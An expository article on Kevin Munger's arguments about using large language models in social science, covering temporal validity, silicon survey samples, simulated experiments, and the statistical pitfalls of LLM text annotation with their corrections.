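# Kevin Munger on large language models as tools of social science research

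## Before ChatGPT: Munger's view of what social science is for

Kevin Munger is a political scientist who studies how people produce, spread and receive political information on the internet. He received his doctorate from New York University in 2018, taught at Pennsylvania State University, and since 2024 has held the Chair of Computational Social Science at the European University Institute in Florence. Munger lists 34 peer-reviewed publications in his October 2025 CV, including articles in the *American Journal of Political Science*, the *Journal of Politics* and *Nature*, and the books *Generation Gap* (2022), on the political influence of the Baby Boomers, and *The YouTube Apparatus* (2024). Since July 2020 he has also written a newsletter, *Never Met a Science*, about how social scientists work and how the internet has changed that work.

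Munger's arguments about artificial intelligence concern large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply to a written instruction, called a prompt. *AI and Research Methods* (2026), a survey chapter, identifies at least six ways political scientists use these models. One is text annotation, which means labeling documents so that the labels can serve as data. For example, a researcher might ask a model to mark whether each of 50,000 parliamentary speeches is about immigration, a job that student assistants used to do by hand.

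A model can also stand in for survey respondents. Researchers might describe a 62-year-old woman from Ohio who calls herself a strong Republican and have the model generate her 2020 vote. Doing this with a thousand descriptions produces a silicon sample, a set of model-generated survey answers. Other researchers have used models in place of human subjects in experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. In one of the studies that Munger attacked in his early 2023 newsletter essay, *I strongly feel that this is an insult to life itself*, a model chose whether to accept or reject the offer. The two uses overlap in survey experiments, where researchers randomly give respondents different wordings or information and compare the answers.

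Munger approached these uses with a view of social science that he had developed before ChatGPT existed, and most of that view concerns time.

### Temporal validity

For Munger, the purpose of social science is practical. In "Temporal Validity as Meta-Science" (2023), he wrote that knowledge should help "align human action with human intention", a phrase quoted in a reply by Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues, *Gnostic notes on temporal validity* (2024). People who use a finding to decide what to do always decide after the research is done, and the world may have changed in between.

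He had set out the problem in a working paper, *Knowledge Decays* (2019). It starts from what social scientists call the credibility revolution, their turn towards randomized experiments and other designs that separate cause from coincidence. Validity is the degree to which a study supports the conclusion that someone draws from it, and a good experiment has high validity for conclusions about the people, place and year it studied. Researchers hope to reach general knowledge by accumulating many such local results. Munger objects that the older results go out of date as new ones are added. Accumulation worked as long as new findings arrived faster than old ones went out of date, and he thinks this no longer holds for research on online behaviour, where the object of study changes fastest.

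Temporal validity is Munger's term for how well a finding from one time holds at a later time. He credits earlier work on the problem by David Karpf, who wrote in 2012 about doing research in "Internet time", and by the economists Mark Rosenzweig and Christopher Udry, who found that some well-known development studies reported inflated effects because their data came from a single year of unusually good rain.

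Munger's own contribution is an account of why better statistics cannot close the gap. He begins with the standard method for carrying a result from one place to another, which he takes from a 2005 paper on job-training programmes by Joseph Hotz, Guido Imbens and Julie Mortimer. Suppose an experiment shows that a message raises turnout by 4 percentage points among people under 40 and by 1 point among everyone older. To predict the effect in a town where a quarter of adults are under 40, a researcher weights each group's effect by its share of the town: 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 points. In general,

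$$\tau_{\text{target}} = \sum_x \tau_{\text{study}}(x)\,\Pr(x \mid \text{target})$$

where $x$ is a type of person, $\tau_{\text{study}}(x)$ is the effect that the experiment found among people of that type, and $\Pr(x \mid \text{target})$ is their share of the new population. The sum gives the right answer only if the two places differ in nothing but their mix of measured types, if the treatment is the same thing in both, and if every type in the new population also appeared in the study.

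The target can also be a later year instead of another town. Eventually the future contains types of people and circumstances that no earlier study could have included, and the formula then requires a $\tau_{\text{study}}(x)$ that nobody has. Munger's example is censorship before the Arab Spring. Control of the media used to give governments favourable coverage, and studies from before the mid-2000s could have measured that effect well, but not how it varied with smartphone ownership. Once enough people carried a camera and an internet connection, the old relationship no longer held.

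The working paper's notation is loose in places. Munger defines $r$ as the shortest interval in which something new appears, then writes that technological progress increases it, which makes sense only if $r$ is a rate. This does not undermine his argument. He concedes that its literal conclusion, that one new circumstance makes all earlier knowledge useless, is extreme. People do carry lessons forward, by judging which past situation most resembles the present one. In his view, that judgement is theory, and no amount of past data can replace it. He uses Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that has seen the farmer bring food every day of its life and has no data from which to predict that he will kill it at Christmas.

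Slow-moving subjects have a milder form of the problem. Munger uses the example of the incumbency advantage, the extra votes a politician wins by already holding office. Both the effect and the electorate change, so one good study can't settle the effect's size permanently. The traits that matter also change. For example, where an incumbent's constituents lived became important once broadband had reached some districts and not others. Researchers therefore have to repeat the study often, on a panel of respondents that they keep refreshing, and revise their ideas about which groups to compare.

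The 2019 paper has mixed evidence on how large the resulting errors are. Rajeev Dehejia and colleagues, using census data from 166 combinations of country and year, found that they could usually predict an effect on family size without bias once they had more than 50 such combinations to learn from. Hunt Allcott, using ten replications of one intervention covering 508,000 households, found extrapolation errors about ten times the reported standard error, though these were across sites, not years. Munger wrote that most social science questions have more pressing sources of error than time. His later working paper with Drew Dimmery, *Bounding Knowledge Decay From Agnostic Temporal Generalization*, derives limits on how fast the uncertainty around an estimate should grow as it ages. In its empirical example, the change in effects over time tended to be much larger than the margin of error that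 researchers report.

### An experiment that others could not run again

Munger's first research project as a graduate student is the clearest example. He programmed Twitter accounts to address users engaging in racist harassment, and in 2017 he published the experiment as a way to reduce it. Other graduate students then wanted to adapt the method. According to Munger (2025) in *Metascience Manquè*, he gave them his code and advice, and they followed his protocol, but Twitter suspended their bots almost immediately because its systems for detecting automated accounts had become stricter.

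This story illustrates every step of the argument. What Munger reported may well have been true of Twitter at the time of the study, but an anti-racism charity that wanted to act on the article a few years later could no longer have delivered the treatment. The result had lost its use, although nobody had shown it to be false. It was also still reproducible, meaning that someone else could get the same result from the same data and procedure, because Munger had posted his replication materials. The story is an anecdote, without a count of how many people tried, but it is first-hand, and the mechanism is easy to believe of any platform whose owner can change the rules overnight.

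Money does not solve the problem. In the same essay, Munger discusses the experiments that 32 academics and Meta researchers ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, at a cost of $25 million. He considers them the best of their kind but notes that nobody can replicate them.

By 2023 he had reduced all this to a contradiction, which Jang and colleagues set out before disputing it. Researchers need to know about the place where they will apply a finding, but that place is in the future, and nobody has knowledge of the future. He concluded that rigorous causal knowledge about subjects that change quickly takes too many resources for what it yields. Where to direct research effort then becomes a question for metascience, the study of how science is done, published and rewarded.

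Jang and colleagues think Munger's argument would count against any causal estimate, since all of them rest on assumptions. Even in a perfect experiment, the analyst normally assumes that treating one person does not affect another. People assume that a light switch will work tomorrow because they understand its mechanism. This reasoning is fair for a light switch but less reassuring for a platform whose mechanism a company can rewrite.

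Their better point is that much of what Munger calls decay is people adapting, which researchers can study and sometimes foresee. When the authorities published hospitals' death rates for surgery, hospitals had an incentive to treat healthier patients, and sicker patients are believed to have fared worse. Anyone who considered the incentives might have predicted this. Twitter's crackdown on bots seems partly similar, since a reader in 2017 could have guessed that the company would get better at catching automated accounts, though not when. Jang and colleagues add that researchers can still learn from a short-lived effect about the period in which it held. After this exchange, Munger's argument remains a strong warning against relying on old estimates, but it is a much weaker reason to stop making new ones.

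### Description, and what careers reward

Adjusting old results to new conditions requires a record of those conditions. Munger assigns this task to quantitative description, which measures what exists without making claims about its causes. In the formula above, the shares $\Pr(x \mid \text{target})$ are descriptive facts, and without them researchers cannot adjust the results of even the most rigorous experiment to new conditions.

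Munger also values description because nobody can go back and collect data that was missed at the time. Scholars now have no full record of how social media spread in its early years. The Pew Research Center did ask Americans about social media before the subject seemed important to politics, and by 2019 one of its survey reports, with 3,500 respondents, had 1,700 citations. A researcher who automates the collection of public data can also keep a series current at almost no cost. The American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, owes much of its influence to asking the same questions year after year.

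In October 2020 Munger acted on this by founding the *Journal of Quantitative Description: Digital Media* with the communication scholar Eszter Hargittai and the political scientist Andy Guess. Hargittai (2020) announced it in *We're starting a new journal!* The journal is free to authors and readers, and it does not publish papers that make causal claims. Typical questions, according to its *About the Journal*, are which parts of the population use a given platform and who is most likely to share videos about fake news.

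Munger acknowledges that description has a weakness, which is that people must choose what to count before they know what will matter. Before anyone could add a smartphone column to a dataset on censorship, an observer who knew the country had to notice that phones were changing how people communicated. He therefore also wants close qualitative observation, and does not expect researchers to find new causes through measurement alone.

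Munger sees the academic career as the larger obstacle. In *Describing the Journal of Quantitative Description*, he complained that the profession treats the paper as its unit of work. His impression, which he has no figures to support, was that graduate students who wrote software many colleagues relied on felt they got too little recognition for it. In the 2025 essay, he wrote that his own newsletter posts on metascience count for nothing in his department's report to its outside reviewers because no journal has peer-reviewed them.

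Munger's 2026 essay *AI Allows More Diversity in the Forms of Social Science* relates this complaint to the need to keep facts current. Updating a measure of partisan hostility is useful, but it isn't novel enough for a paper, while a new survey experiment is. Academics therefore tend to leave such updates to journalists and Pew. The essay goes on to propose other forms of publication. In 2023, Munger borrowed the phrase "the production of papers" from the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar to describe what he thought his colleagues were really doing, and he called himself complicit because he had run many survey experiments. Large language models would soon allow researchers with these incentives to produce survey answers for almost nothing.

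### Models with a training cut-off

Temporal validity seems well suited to language models, whose training text stops at some date, but Munger does not make the connection in either his 2023 or his 2026 essay. He comes closest in *Knowledge Decays*, where he discusses what data scientists call concept drift, in which the relationship between the data and the outcome shifts until the knowledge in a model trained on old data "has fully decayed". Two pages later, however, he describes models that turn raw data into useful measures as highly temporally valid. He was writing in 2019 and did not have silicon samples or LLM annotation in mind.

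Extending his argument to LLMs is therefore an inference, though a short one. A researcher might use a silicon sample to study a candidate who entered politics after the model's cut-off. The researcher can describe her in the prompt, but the model can only extrapolate voters' responses to her from text about earlier candidates, so $\tau_{\text{study}}(x)$ is again missing. People interviewed this week know about this week's events, including ones the researcher has not thought to mention. Annotation runs a similar risk when a slogan changes its meaning, but a researcher can catch that mistake by reading a few hundred recent documents, whereas the equivalent check on a silicon sample is to interview people.

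A fixed model sharpens the trade-off between reproducibility and current information. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and rerun a study years later, which helps reproducibility, but the model's information about the world will be years old by then. Researchers can use a proprietary model only through its owner's service, so if the owner replaces it with a more current one, nobody can repeat the original study.

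A survey of people also starts to go out of date as soon as the last interview ends, and developers release new models so often that a model's training cut-off may be more recent than the fieldwork in a newly published article. If the passage of time is the only concern, Munger's argument is a reason not to ask a model about whatever has changed since its training data ended, but it gives little reason to avoid using one to study the 2016 election.

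## 2023: the objection to replacing human subjects, and the evidence since

Munger published *I strongly feel that this is an insult to life itself* about three months after ChatGPT's public release. The title quotes the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki, who said it after young technologists showed him an animation of a deformed human figure. Munger had the same reaction to three working papers that replaced human subjects with language models.

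One of them, *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), was written by political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University. They made silicon samples based on thousands of real survey respondents. They gave GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, a short first-person description of each respondent and had it continue the text, for example after the words "In 2016, I voted for". They wanted to know how far the model reproduced the links between background and opinion found in real groups, which they call algorithmic fidelity. In one test, 2,873 people judged four-word descriptions of Democrats or Republicans, some written by GPT-3 and some by humans. They thought humans had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the human lists. In another test, GPT-3 predicted a respondent's answer to one survey question from their answers to eleven others. The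 associations between answers were about as strong as among people.

Economists assign preferences and a budget to *Homo economicus*, the imaginary person of economic theory, and then work out what he would do. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), the economist John Horton proposed assigning them to a language model instead and observing what it does. The 2026 version, which Horton wrote with Apostolos Filippas and Benjamin Manning, reports that models' results in several well-known experiments were qualitatively similar to people's.

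Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai prompted a model to act as many different participants and reran famous studies. These included the ultimatum game and Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter orders participants to give another person what they believe are electric shocks. Munger reads their results as showing that the model was even more obedient than Milgram's subjects.

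### What Munger objected to, and what he accepted

Munger wrote "We study humans!" and asked how social scientists could want to eliminate their own object of study. This argument is not enough on its own, since scientists in many fields study simulations without losing interest in what they are simulating.

Munger argued that online experiments such as the ultimatum game, with its two possible answers, reduce subjects to "a set of eyes and a finger". If a model then reproduces the result, he concludes that the experiment had already removed whatever is hard to simulate about people: "SO MUCH THE WORSE FOR THE TOYS." He accepts that this counts against the human experiments as much as the simulated ones. The argument also suggests that models should do well on short text-based tasks with few possible answers, and worse as the setting comes closer to ordinary life.

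Munger was also angry about the papers' remarks on ethics. Horton had written that his experiments raised no ethical concerns related to human subjects, while Argyle and colleagues warned that others could use such models for manipulation and called for standards. Munger thought these passages were a formality, like a statement about replication data, and that they let researchers avoid asking whether they should be doing this research at all. The simulated Milgram experiment horrified him. He called the original evil and thought it absurd to discuss it in the language of ethics boards.

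This part of the essay is the least convincing. If Milgram did wrong by what he put his participants through, a simulation has no participants to harm unless models can suffer, which Munger does not argue. Instead, he compares language models to cars. Early decisions about cars shaped societies that now can't easily do without them, so he wanted a strong presumption against adopting language models. That argument supports caution about the technology in general rather than about simulated subjects in particular.

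Finally, he argued that the real aim was cheaper papers. He compared *Out of One, Many*, by Argyle and colleagues, with a 2012 article that tested workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks, as survey subjects. The 2012 article had 4,600 citations, and Munger thought researchers often cited it to say "we're allowed to use MTurk for this survey experiment". He asked whether *Out of One, Many* would be cited in the same way to justify using GPT-3. He wrote that if Argyle and colleagues would be horrified by that, they agreed with him.

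Munger accepted some uses of language models. He called it reasonable to pilot an experiment on a model first, for example to see whether a question's wording matters, and he expected models to help with reviewing literature. He said they could also help generate theories, but "so can LSD, or an aimless stroll". He held that a tool may extend what researchers can do as long as people stay at the centre.

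Munger was not entirely fair to Argyle and colleagues when he described their stated goal as removing the human from the whole process. They mostly recommend silicon samples for exploring hypotheses before a costly human study, a use he accepts. But they also write that researchers can use models "prior to or in the absence of human data", which goes well beyond piloting. Munger complained that they gave no example of an insight from the model. They do list conclusions that a researcher could have drawn from GPT-3 alone, for $29. One is that people describe the two parties with different stereotypes, which political scientists already knew.

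### Predicting the votes of strong partisans

Munger's most concrete criticism concerns the finding that GPT-3's predictions for 2020 matched the reported votes of 97% of people who called themselves strong Democrats or strong Republicans. The prompt included each person's party, so assuming that everyone voted for their own party would also have predicted well. Munger put the accuracy of that rule at 94.5%, based on Pew's analysis of verified votes. On those figures, GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the rule.

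The 97% is correct, and Argyle and colleagues report the same figure for 2012 and 2016. The 94.5% is less certain. According to The Hill's *Biden broadened Democratic base, cut into Trump coalition*, Trump won 92% of Republican voters and Biden won 94% of Democrats, an average of 93%.

The two figures also aren't quite comparable. The party totals include people with weak attachments, and loyalty varies within a party. In Brookings' *New 2020 voter data*, Biden won 98% of liberal Democrats but 91% of moderate and conservative ones. Argyle and colleagues also counted only votes for the two main candidates, which excludes partisans who voted for a third party. Both differences suggest that the simple rule would score above 94.5% on the strong partisans in their sample and might equal the model, so a fairer comparison would probably help Munger's case.

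The results for other voters show how much GPT-3 depended on party. These are the shares of respondents whose vote it predicted correctly:

| Respondents | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Independents who lean to a party | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Other independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |
| Everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |

In 2020 the model did barely better than a coin toss between two candidates at predicting the votes of independents with no leaning. Argyle and colleagues reply that such voters are hard for anyone to predict. That is true, but they are also the voters researchers most need to survey.

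The totals were less accurate than the 97% suggests. GPT-3 put Trump's share of the two-party vote in 2020 at 47.2%, while the human respondents gave him 41.2%. That 6-point error in his share is a 12-point error in the gap between the candidates. The errors in share for 2012 and 2016 were smaller, at 1.3 and 4.5 points. Only the 2020 election came after GPT-3's training text ended, so the larger error fits Munger's idea of temporal validity, though one election can't establish the cause.

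### Can models predict experiments?

Experiments are a harder test because random assignment gives each group the same mix of people, so knowing a person's party doesn't help much in predicting the results. For *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. All the experiments used nationally representative American samples and were preregistered, meaning the researchers had recorded their plans in advance. The team had GPT-4 simulate the answers of people who had read each version of the experimental text, and took the difference between the simulated groups as the predicted effect.

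These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues with slightly different data, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model was not just recalling results.

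This is the best evidence against Munger's claim that such work has nothing to do with simulating humans. A model that can predict which of two unpublished messages will move Americans more contains some information about Americans. The evidence does less to weaken his point about toys, since most participants in survey experiments read a text and pick an answer, as in the setting he described. In the *Nature* study, correlations were lower for a second set of 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments at once. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), a defence of simulation by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, notes that the earlier version found low correlations with field experiments and with differences in how demographic groups respond to a treatment.

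There is some evidence on the other side. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Chen and colleagues in which models predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics with about 78% accuracy. To interpret that figure, we would need to know how well a simple guess would have done, as Munger asked about the 97%.

GPT-4 was much worse at judging how large an effect would be. Its estimates were about twice the real size, according to Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the study. This matters for piloting, the use that Munger accepted. The number of participants an experiment needs depends on the size of the effect:

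$$n \propto \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the effect and $\sigma$ is how much people's answers vary. A researcher who believes $\delta$ is twice its real size will recruit a quarter of the people needed. An experiment planned to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect would then have about a 29% chance.

Models also find effects that don't exist. Cui and colleagues used models to rerun 156 psychology and management experiments, a study described by Hullman, Broska and colleagues in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026). The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. If 10 of 100 possible treatments worked, a model with those rates would flag 8 of the 10 that work and 75 of the 90 that don't, so a flagged treatment would be no more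 likely to work than one chosen at random. Those are the highest rates Cui and colleagues found, and other models produced fewer false positives.

Language models are better used to rank treatments than to predict whether each one works. Bickley reports that GPT-4 was often good at ranking, and that combining its predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. So the evidence supports Munger's approval of piloting when researchers use a model to choose which of several messages to test on people first, but not when they use it to decide how many people to recruit or whether to run the study.

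### How much depends on the researcher's settings

Anyone who makes a silicon sample must choose a model, a prompt format, how much to say about each person, and a temperature, which controls how random the answers are. To measure how much those choices matter, Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 real people under 252 combinations of settings. The people had answered questions about whether the world is just and about their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.26. In the silicon samples, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. One set-up with GPT-3.5 came close, at 0.24, but raising its temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed the estimate to −0.18.

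Some of this reflects the small number of people. When Cummins split them randomly in half and used one half to predict the correlation in the other, the median error was 0.24. The median error for silicon samples was 0.26, so a typical silicon sample did nearly as well as another group of about forty people. However, the settings that most often beat the human half gave the model little or no information about the people it was simulating, although the method is supposed to work by describing them.

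Cummins then repeated the test in which Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 predict a twelfth answer from eleven others, using 500 of the respondents and 66 combinations of settings. Across the 53 combinations that produced enough usable output, the correlation between the human pattern of associations and the simulated one ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the original GPT-3 data. A researcher could report that silicon samples work well or badly, and defend the settings either way. Newer models were not consistently better.

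Horton had already warned that a researcher could try many variations of an experiment on a model and then recruit people only for the one with the biggest effect. He suggested keeping a public record of every attempt. Munger quoted this as proof that the goal was to produce papers rather than to think. But Horton's example still ends with a test on people, which can expose a false result from the model. A study that uses only a silicon sample has no such check outside the researcher's own choices.

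The obvious remedy is to choose the settings that best match some human data, then check them on other people. When Cummins tried this with the 85 people, the best settings missed the correlation by 0.003 in the half used to choose them and by 0.381 in the other half. With the 500 survey respondents, the match fell only from 0.877 to 0.804. The remedy therefore seems to need a fairly large human sample, and Cummins asks why a researcher who has to collect one wouldn't simply use it.

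### When simulated answers can support a conclusion

Hullman and colleagues set out conditions a model would have to meet to replace human subjects outright. The study material must not overlap with the model's training data, or the model's accuracy on familiar questions will exaggerate its accuracy on new ones. The model's errors must also be unrelated to whatever the researcher is comparing, which good average accuracy does not guarantee.

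Suppose Democrats and Republicans both give $50 to a charity on average, and a model guesses $55 for Democrats and $45 for Republicans. Its average error is zero, but a researcher who relied on it would report a $10 gap that doesn't exist. In a simple regression, the bias is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Z,\varepsilon)}{\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

where $Z$ is 1 for a Democrat and 0 for a Republican, and $\varepsilon$ is the model's error. With equal numbers of each, this gives 2.5 / 0.25 = $10.

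Errors of this kind do occur. Hullman and colleagues cite several comparisons in which simulated answers varied less than people's, and one in which a model told to speak as a member of a group sounded more like outsiders' idea of the group than like its members. In Cui and colleagues' replications, the success rate fell from 77% to 42% for studies on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. To be confident that a model had no such errors in a new study, a researcher would already have to know what people would say, and so wouldn't need the simulation.

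The alternative is to interview some people and use the model to make their answers go further. One method, prediction-powered inference, estimates an average as

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{people}} - \lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{same people}} - \bar f_{\text{large sample}}\right)$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average of real answers, $\bar f$ is the average of the model's predictions, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the model gets. Say that 52% of 500 people support a policy. The model predicts 60% for those same people and 58% for a much larger sample drawn from the same population. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 52 − (60 − 58) = 50%. The model is 8 points too high for the people interviewed, but that error appears in both of its averages and cancels. What remains is its information that the 500 were slightly more favourable than the population.

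So far the gains are modest. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones made the result as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have, a gain of about 13%. In another, on two large social surveys, the gain was at most 14%. Better models may raise those figures, but some people change their answers from one week to the next, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. The method also meets Munger's condition, because it bases the estimate on real answers and uses the model only to adjust it.

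### A licence to skip people?

Defenders of simulation expect it to improve, and they want to use it for work that surveys do badly. Anthis said in a Stanford University article (2025) that social science needs tools that can "keep pace" with technology and society, and that another year of work could bring substantial improvements. Others whom Hullman and colleagues cite hope to simulate political elites and small minorities, to give long questionnaires without tiring respondents, or to run experiments too risky for human subjects. Speed is an advantage, and Munger himself had complained that research on the internet goes out of date too quickly. The case for simulating hard-to-reach groups is weaker, because researchers have few members of those groups to check the model against.

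Telling the model more about each person can improve a simulation. Park and colleagues built "digital twins" from long interviews with about 1,000 people, and Hullman and colleagues report that the twins reproduced these people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. But Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reported on a more recent study in which digital twins failed to replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

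Munger's question about permission now has a partial answer. Cummins reports that *Out of One, Many* has more than 1,300 citations, but some of them, including Cummins's own, criticise the method, so the total doesn't show how many authors treat the paper as permission. The reasoning Munger feared has been published, though. Hullman and colleagues describe researchers who showed that models behave like people in trust games and concluded that models can be used to study human trust more broadly. Others argued that a model can substitute for consumers because it responds realistically to price changes.

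The survey industry has moved in the same direction. Toluna, Ipsos and Qualtrics, which sell survey research or survey software, now market synthetic respondents or panels as a supplement to human respondents or, as Cummins notes, a replacement for them. Pollsters are also discussing the method. Bickley reports that critics worry the public will lose trust in polls if companies present simulations as real opinion.

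## 2023 to 2026: machine annotation, reproducibility and proprietary models

Munger had used machines to measure text well before ChatGPT. In *Measuring and Explaining Political Sophistication through Textual Complexity*, Benoit, Munger and Spirling (2019) asked how difficult political speeches are and whether they have become simpler. Scholars usually answered such questions with the Flesch Reading Ease score, a formula based on sentence length and syllables per word. Rudolf Flesch had fitted it to schoolchildren's reading comprehension in the 1940s, and nobody had tested how well it worked for adults reading about politics.

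The three authors took passages of one or two sentences from State of the Union addresses and asked online workers which of two passages was easier to understand. They collected 19,810 answers, about a third of them to test questions and attention checks that exposed careless workers. A statistical model then turned the answers into an easiness score $\lambda$ for each passage, such that

$$\Pr(i \text{ easier than } j)=\frac{e^{\lambda_i}}{e^{\lambda_i}+e^{\lambda_j}}$$

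For example, a passage by Bill Clinton about schools scored −2.64 and one by George W. Bush about Iraq scored −2.93, so Clinton's has a 57% chance of being the easier one.

To score speeches that no worker had read, the authors looked for features of the text that predicted easiness. They settled on word length, sentence length, the share of nouns, and the rarity of the passage's rarest word. They measured rarity against books from the same decade as the speech, because a word like "husbandry" was much more common in the 1790s than it is now.

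Their formula predicted 74.1% of the workers' choices, compared with 71.9% for Flesch's. Refitting the weights on Flesch's two variables to the workers' answers gave 73.7%, so most of the gain came from asking adults about political text. They called human interpretation the "gold standard". Their formula is short enough to print, and anyone who applies it to the same speech gets the same score.

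Munger does not appear to have written anything devoted to LLM annotation or proprietary models. His nearest remark is a 2026 proposal that AI extract the theories, methods and tests from all published quantitative work. His 2019 co-authors, Benoit and Arthur Spirling, have both addressed these subjects. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) present LLMs as a scalable alternative to human experts for interpreting political texts, and Spirling has warned against relying on models that companies control.

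### From codebook to labels

An annotation project starts with a codebook, the written rules for what counts as, say, an emotional appeal in a speech. Argyle, Busby and Gubler use this example in *The Science of Quantitative Social Science in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) because scholars disagree about it. Some study separate emotions, and others only positive and negative feeling. A researcher who skips the codebook and asks a model to find emotional appeals will probably get sensible-looking labels. But if the results contradict earlier work, the researcher can't tell whether they are a discovery or the product of a different definition. Argyle, Busby and Gubler, who also worked on *Out of One, Many*, think too much current research is closer to this approach than to careful measurement.

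The researcher then turns the codebook into a prompt. Ornstein, Blasingame and Truscott (2025), in *How to train your stochastic parrot*, did this for 945 tweets about the US Supreme Court. One of them read "Way to go SCOTUS! You really celebrated PRIDE Month." A reader can tell this is sarcastic only by knowing that the Court had just ruled for a baker who refused to make a same-sex couple's wedding cake. The prompt therefore included this background, along with a few tweets the researchers had already labelled. Across this and three other tasks, they found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 performed about as well as human coders at a fraction of the cost. The researchers had registered their prompts in advance, so they could not keep rewriting them until the results looked good.

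There is less agreement on which prompt or model to choose. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on four political science tasks, using material such as parliamentary speeches and newspaper excerpts. Two popular techniques, giving the model a character to play and telling it to reason before answering, each sometimes improved the labels and sometimes made them worse. No model was best on every task, and medium-sized models often matched or beat the largest in their family.

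An LLM may not be the right tool for annotating text. In *Are chatbots reliable text annotators*, Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT and open models with a much smaller program they trained on human-labelled tweets. The small program generally did better. McLaren and colleagues likewise accept that such programs still do better on many tasks. Both comparisons used models from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rankings may well have changed since.

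Because general advice is unreliable, McLaren and colleagues recommend testing the candidates against human labels before labelling the whole collection. If the researcher revises the prompt after seeing its mistakes, the final test needs a separate set of human-labelled documents. Otherwise the prompt may suit the documents used to improve it and do worse on the rest.

### How a model with 92% accuracy can produce a false finding

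High accuracy is not enough when the labels go into a further analysis, as Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, warn. Suppose a researcher wants to compare how hostile two groups are online, and that 30% of the posts in each group are in fact hostile. The model catches 90% of the hostile posts in the first group but only 80% in the second, perhaps because the second group uses slang that the model knows less well. In both groups it wrongly flags 5% of the other posts. The share it reports is

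$$\hat p = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the true share, $s$ is the proportion of hostile posts it catches and $f$ is the proportion of other posts it wrongly flags. That gives 0.9 × 30 + 0.05 × 70 = 30.5% for the first group and 0.8 × 30 + 0.05 × 70 = 27.5% for the second. The model has labelled 92% of all posts correctly, and it has also created a gap of 3 percentage points that does not exist.

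The gap is about 1.5 standard errors with 1,000 posts per group, which most researchers would put down to chance, but about 4.7 with 10,000, which they would report with confidence. Because annotation is cheap, researchers can easily get enough data to make the mistake more convincing.

Model errors can also make real differences between groups look smaller. If a model correctly flags 80% of hostile posts in both groups and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 7.5.

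Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a conclusion. They used 18 models to repeat 37 annotation tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the resulting 13 million labels. The conclusion was wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and about half with the smallest. Missed effects were more common than false ones. The risk varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology with some models.

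Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong when its statistical significance differed from the reference result, so a shift from p = 0.04 to p = 0.06 counts as an error even though the two results are nearly the same. Error rates approached 70% for results close to the usual 0.05 threshold. Better models made fewer errors, so current ones probably do better than those of 2025. But a third is a high error rate for the best models then available, and even very accurate ones sometimes led to wrong conclusions.

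The study calls the problem "LLM hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one is significant. It can happen by accident or on purpose. By choosing among the models and a handful of prompt wordings, a dishonest researcher could have found a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed, and reversed the direction of 68.3% of the real effects. Prompt choices explained less than 1% of the variation in risk, so careful wording does little to protect an honest researcher, but a dishonest one needs only a single wording that gives the desired answer. A paper on AI scientists that Munger co-signed cites the study.

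### Correcting the errors with human labels

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, offer a remedy that economists have long used for bad measurements. The researcher hand-labels a small random sample, measures how far the model is off, and adjusts the overall result:

$$\hat p_{\text{corrected}} = \bar m_{\text{all}} + \left(\bar h_{\text{sample}} - \bar m_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

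Here $\bar m$ is the share of posts that the model labels hostile, and $\bar h$ is the share that people label hostile. The idea is the same as in the correction for simulated survey answers, with human labels in place of interviews.

In the example, the hand-labelled posts would show on average that the model's estimate is 0.5 points too high for the first group and 2.5 points too low for the second. Correcting these errors brings both shares to 30%, and the gap disappears. The researcher has to correct each group separately. If the researcher pooled the two samples, the model would appear to be 1 point too low on average, and adding 1 point to both groups would leave the false gap at 3 points.

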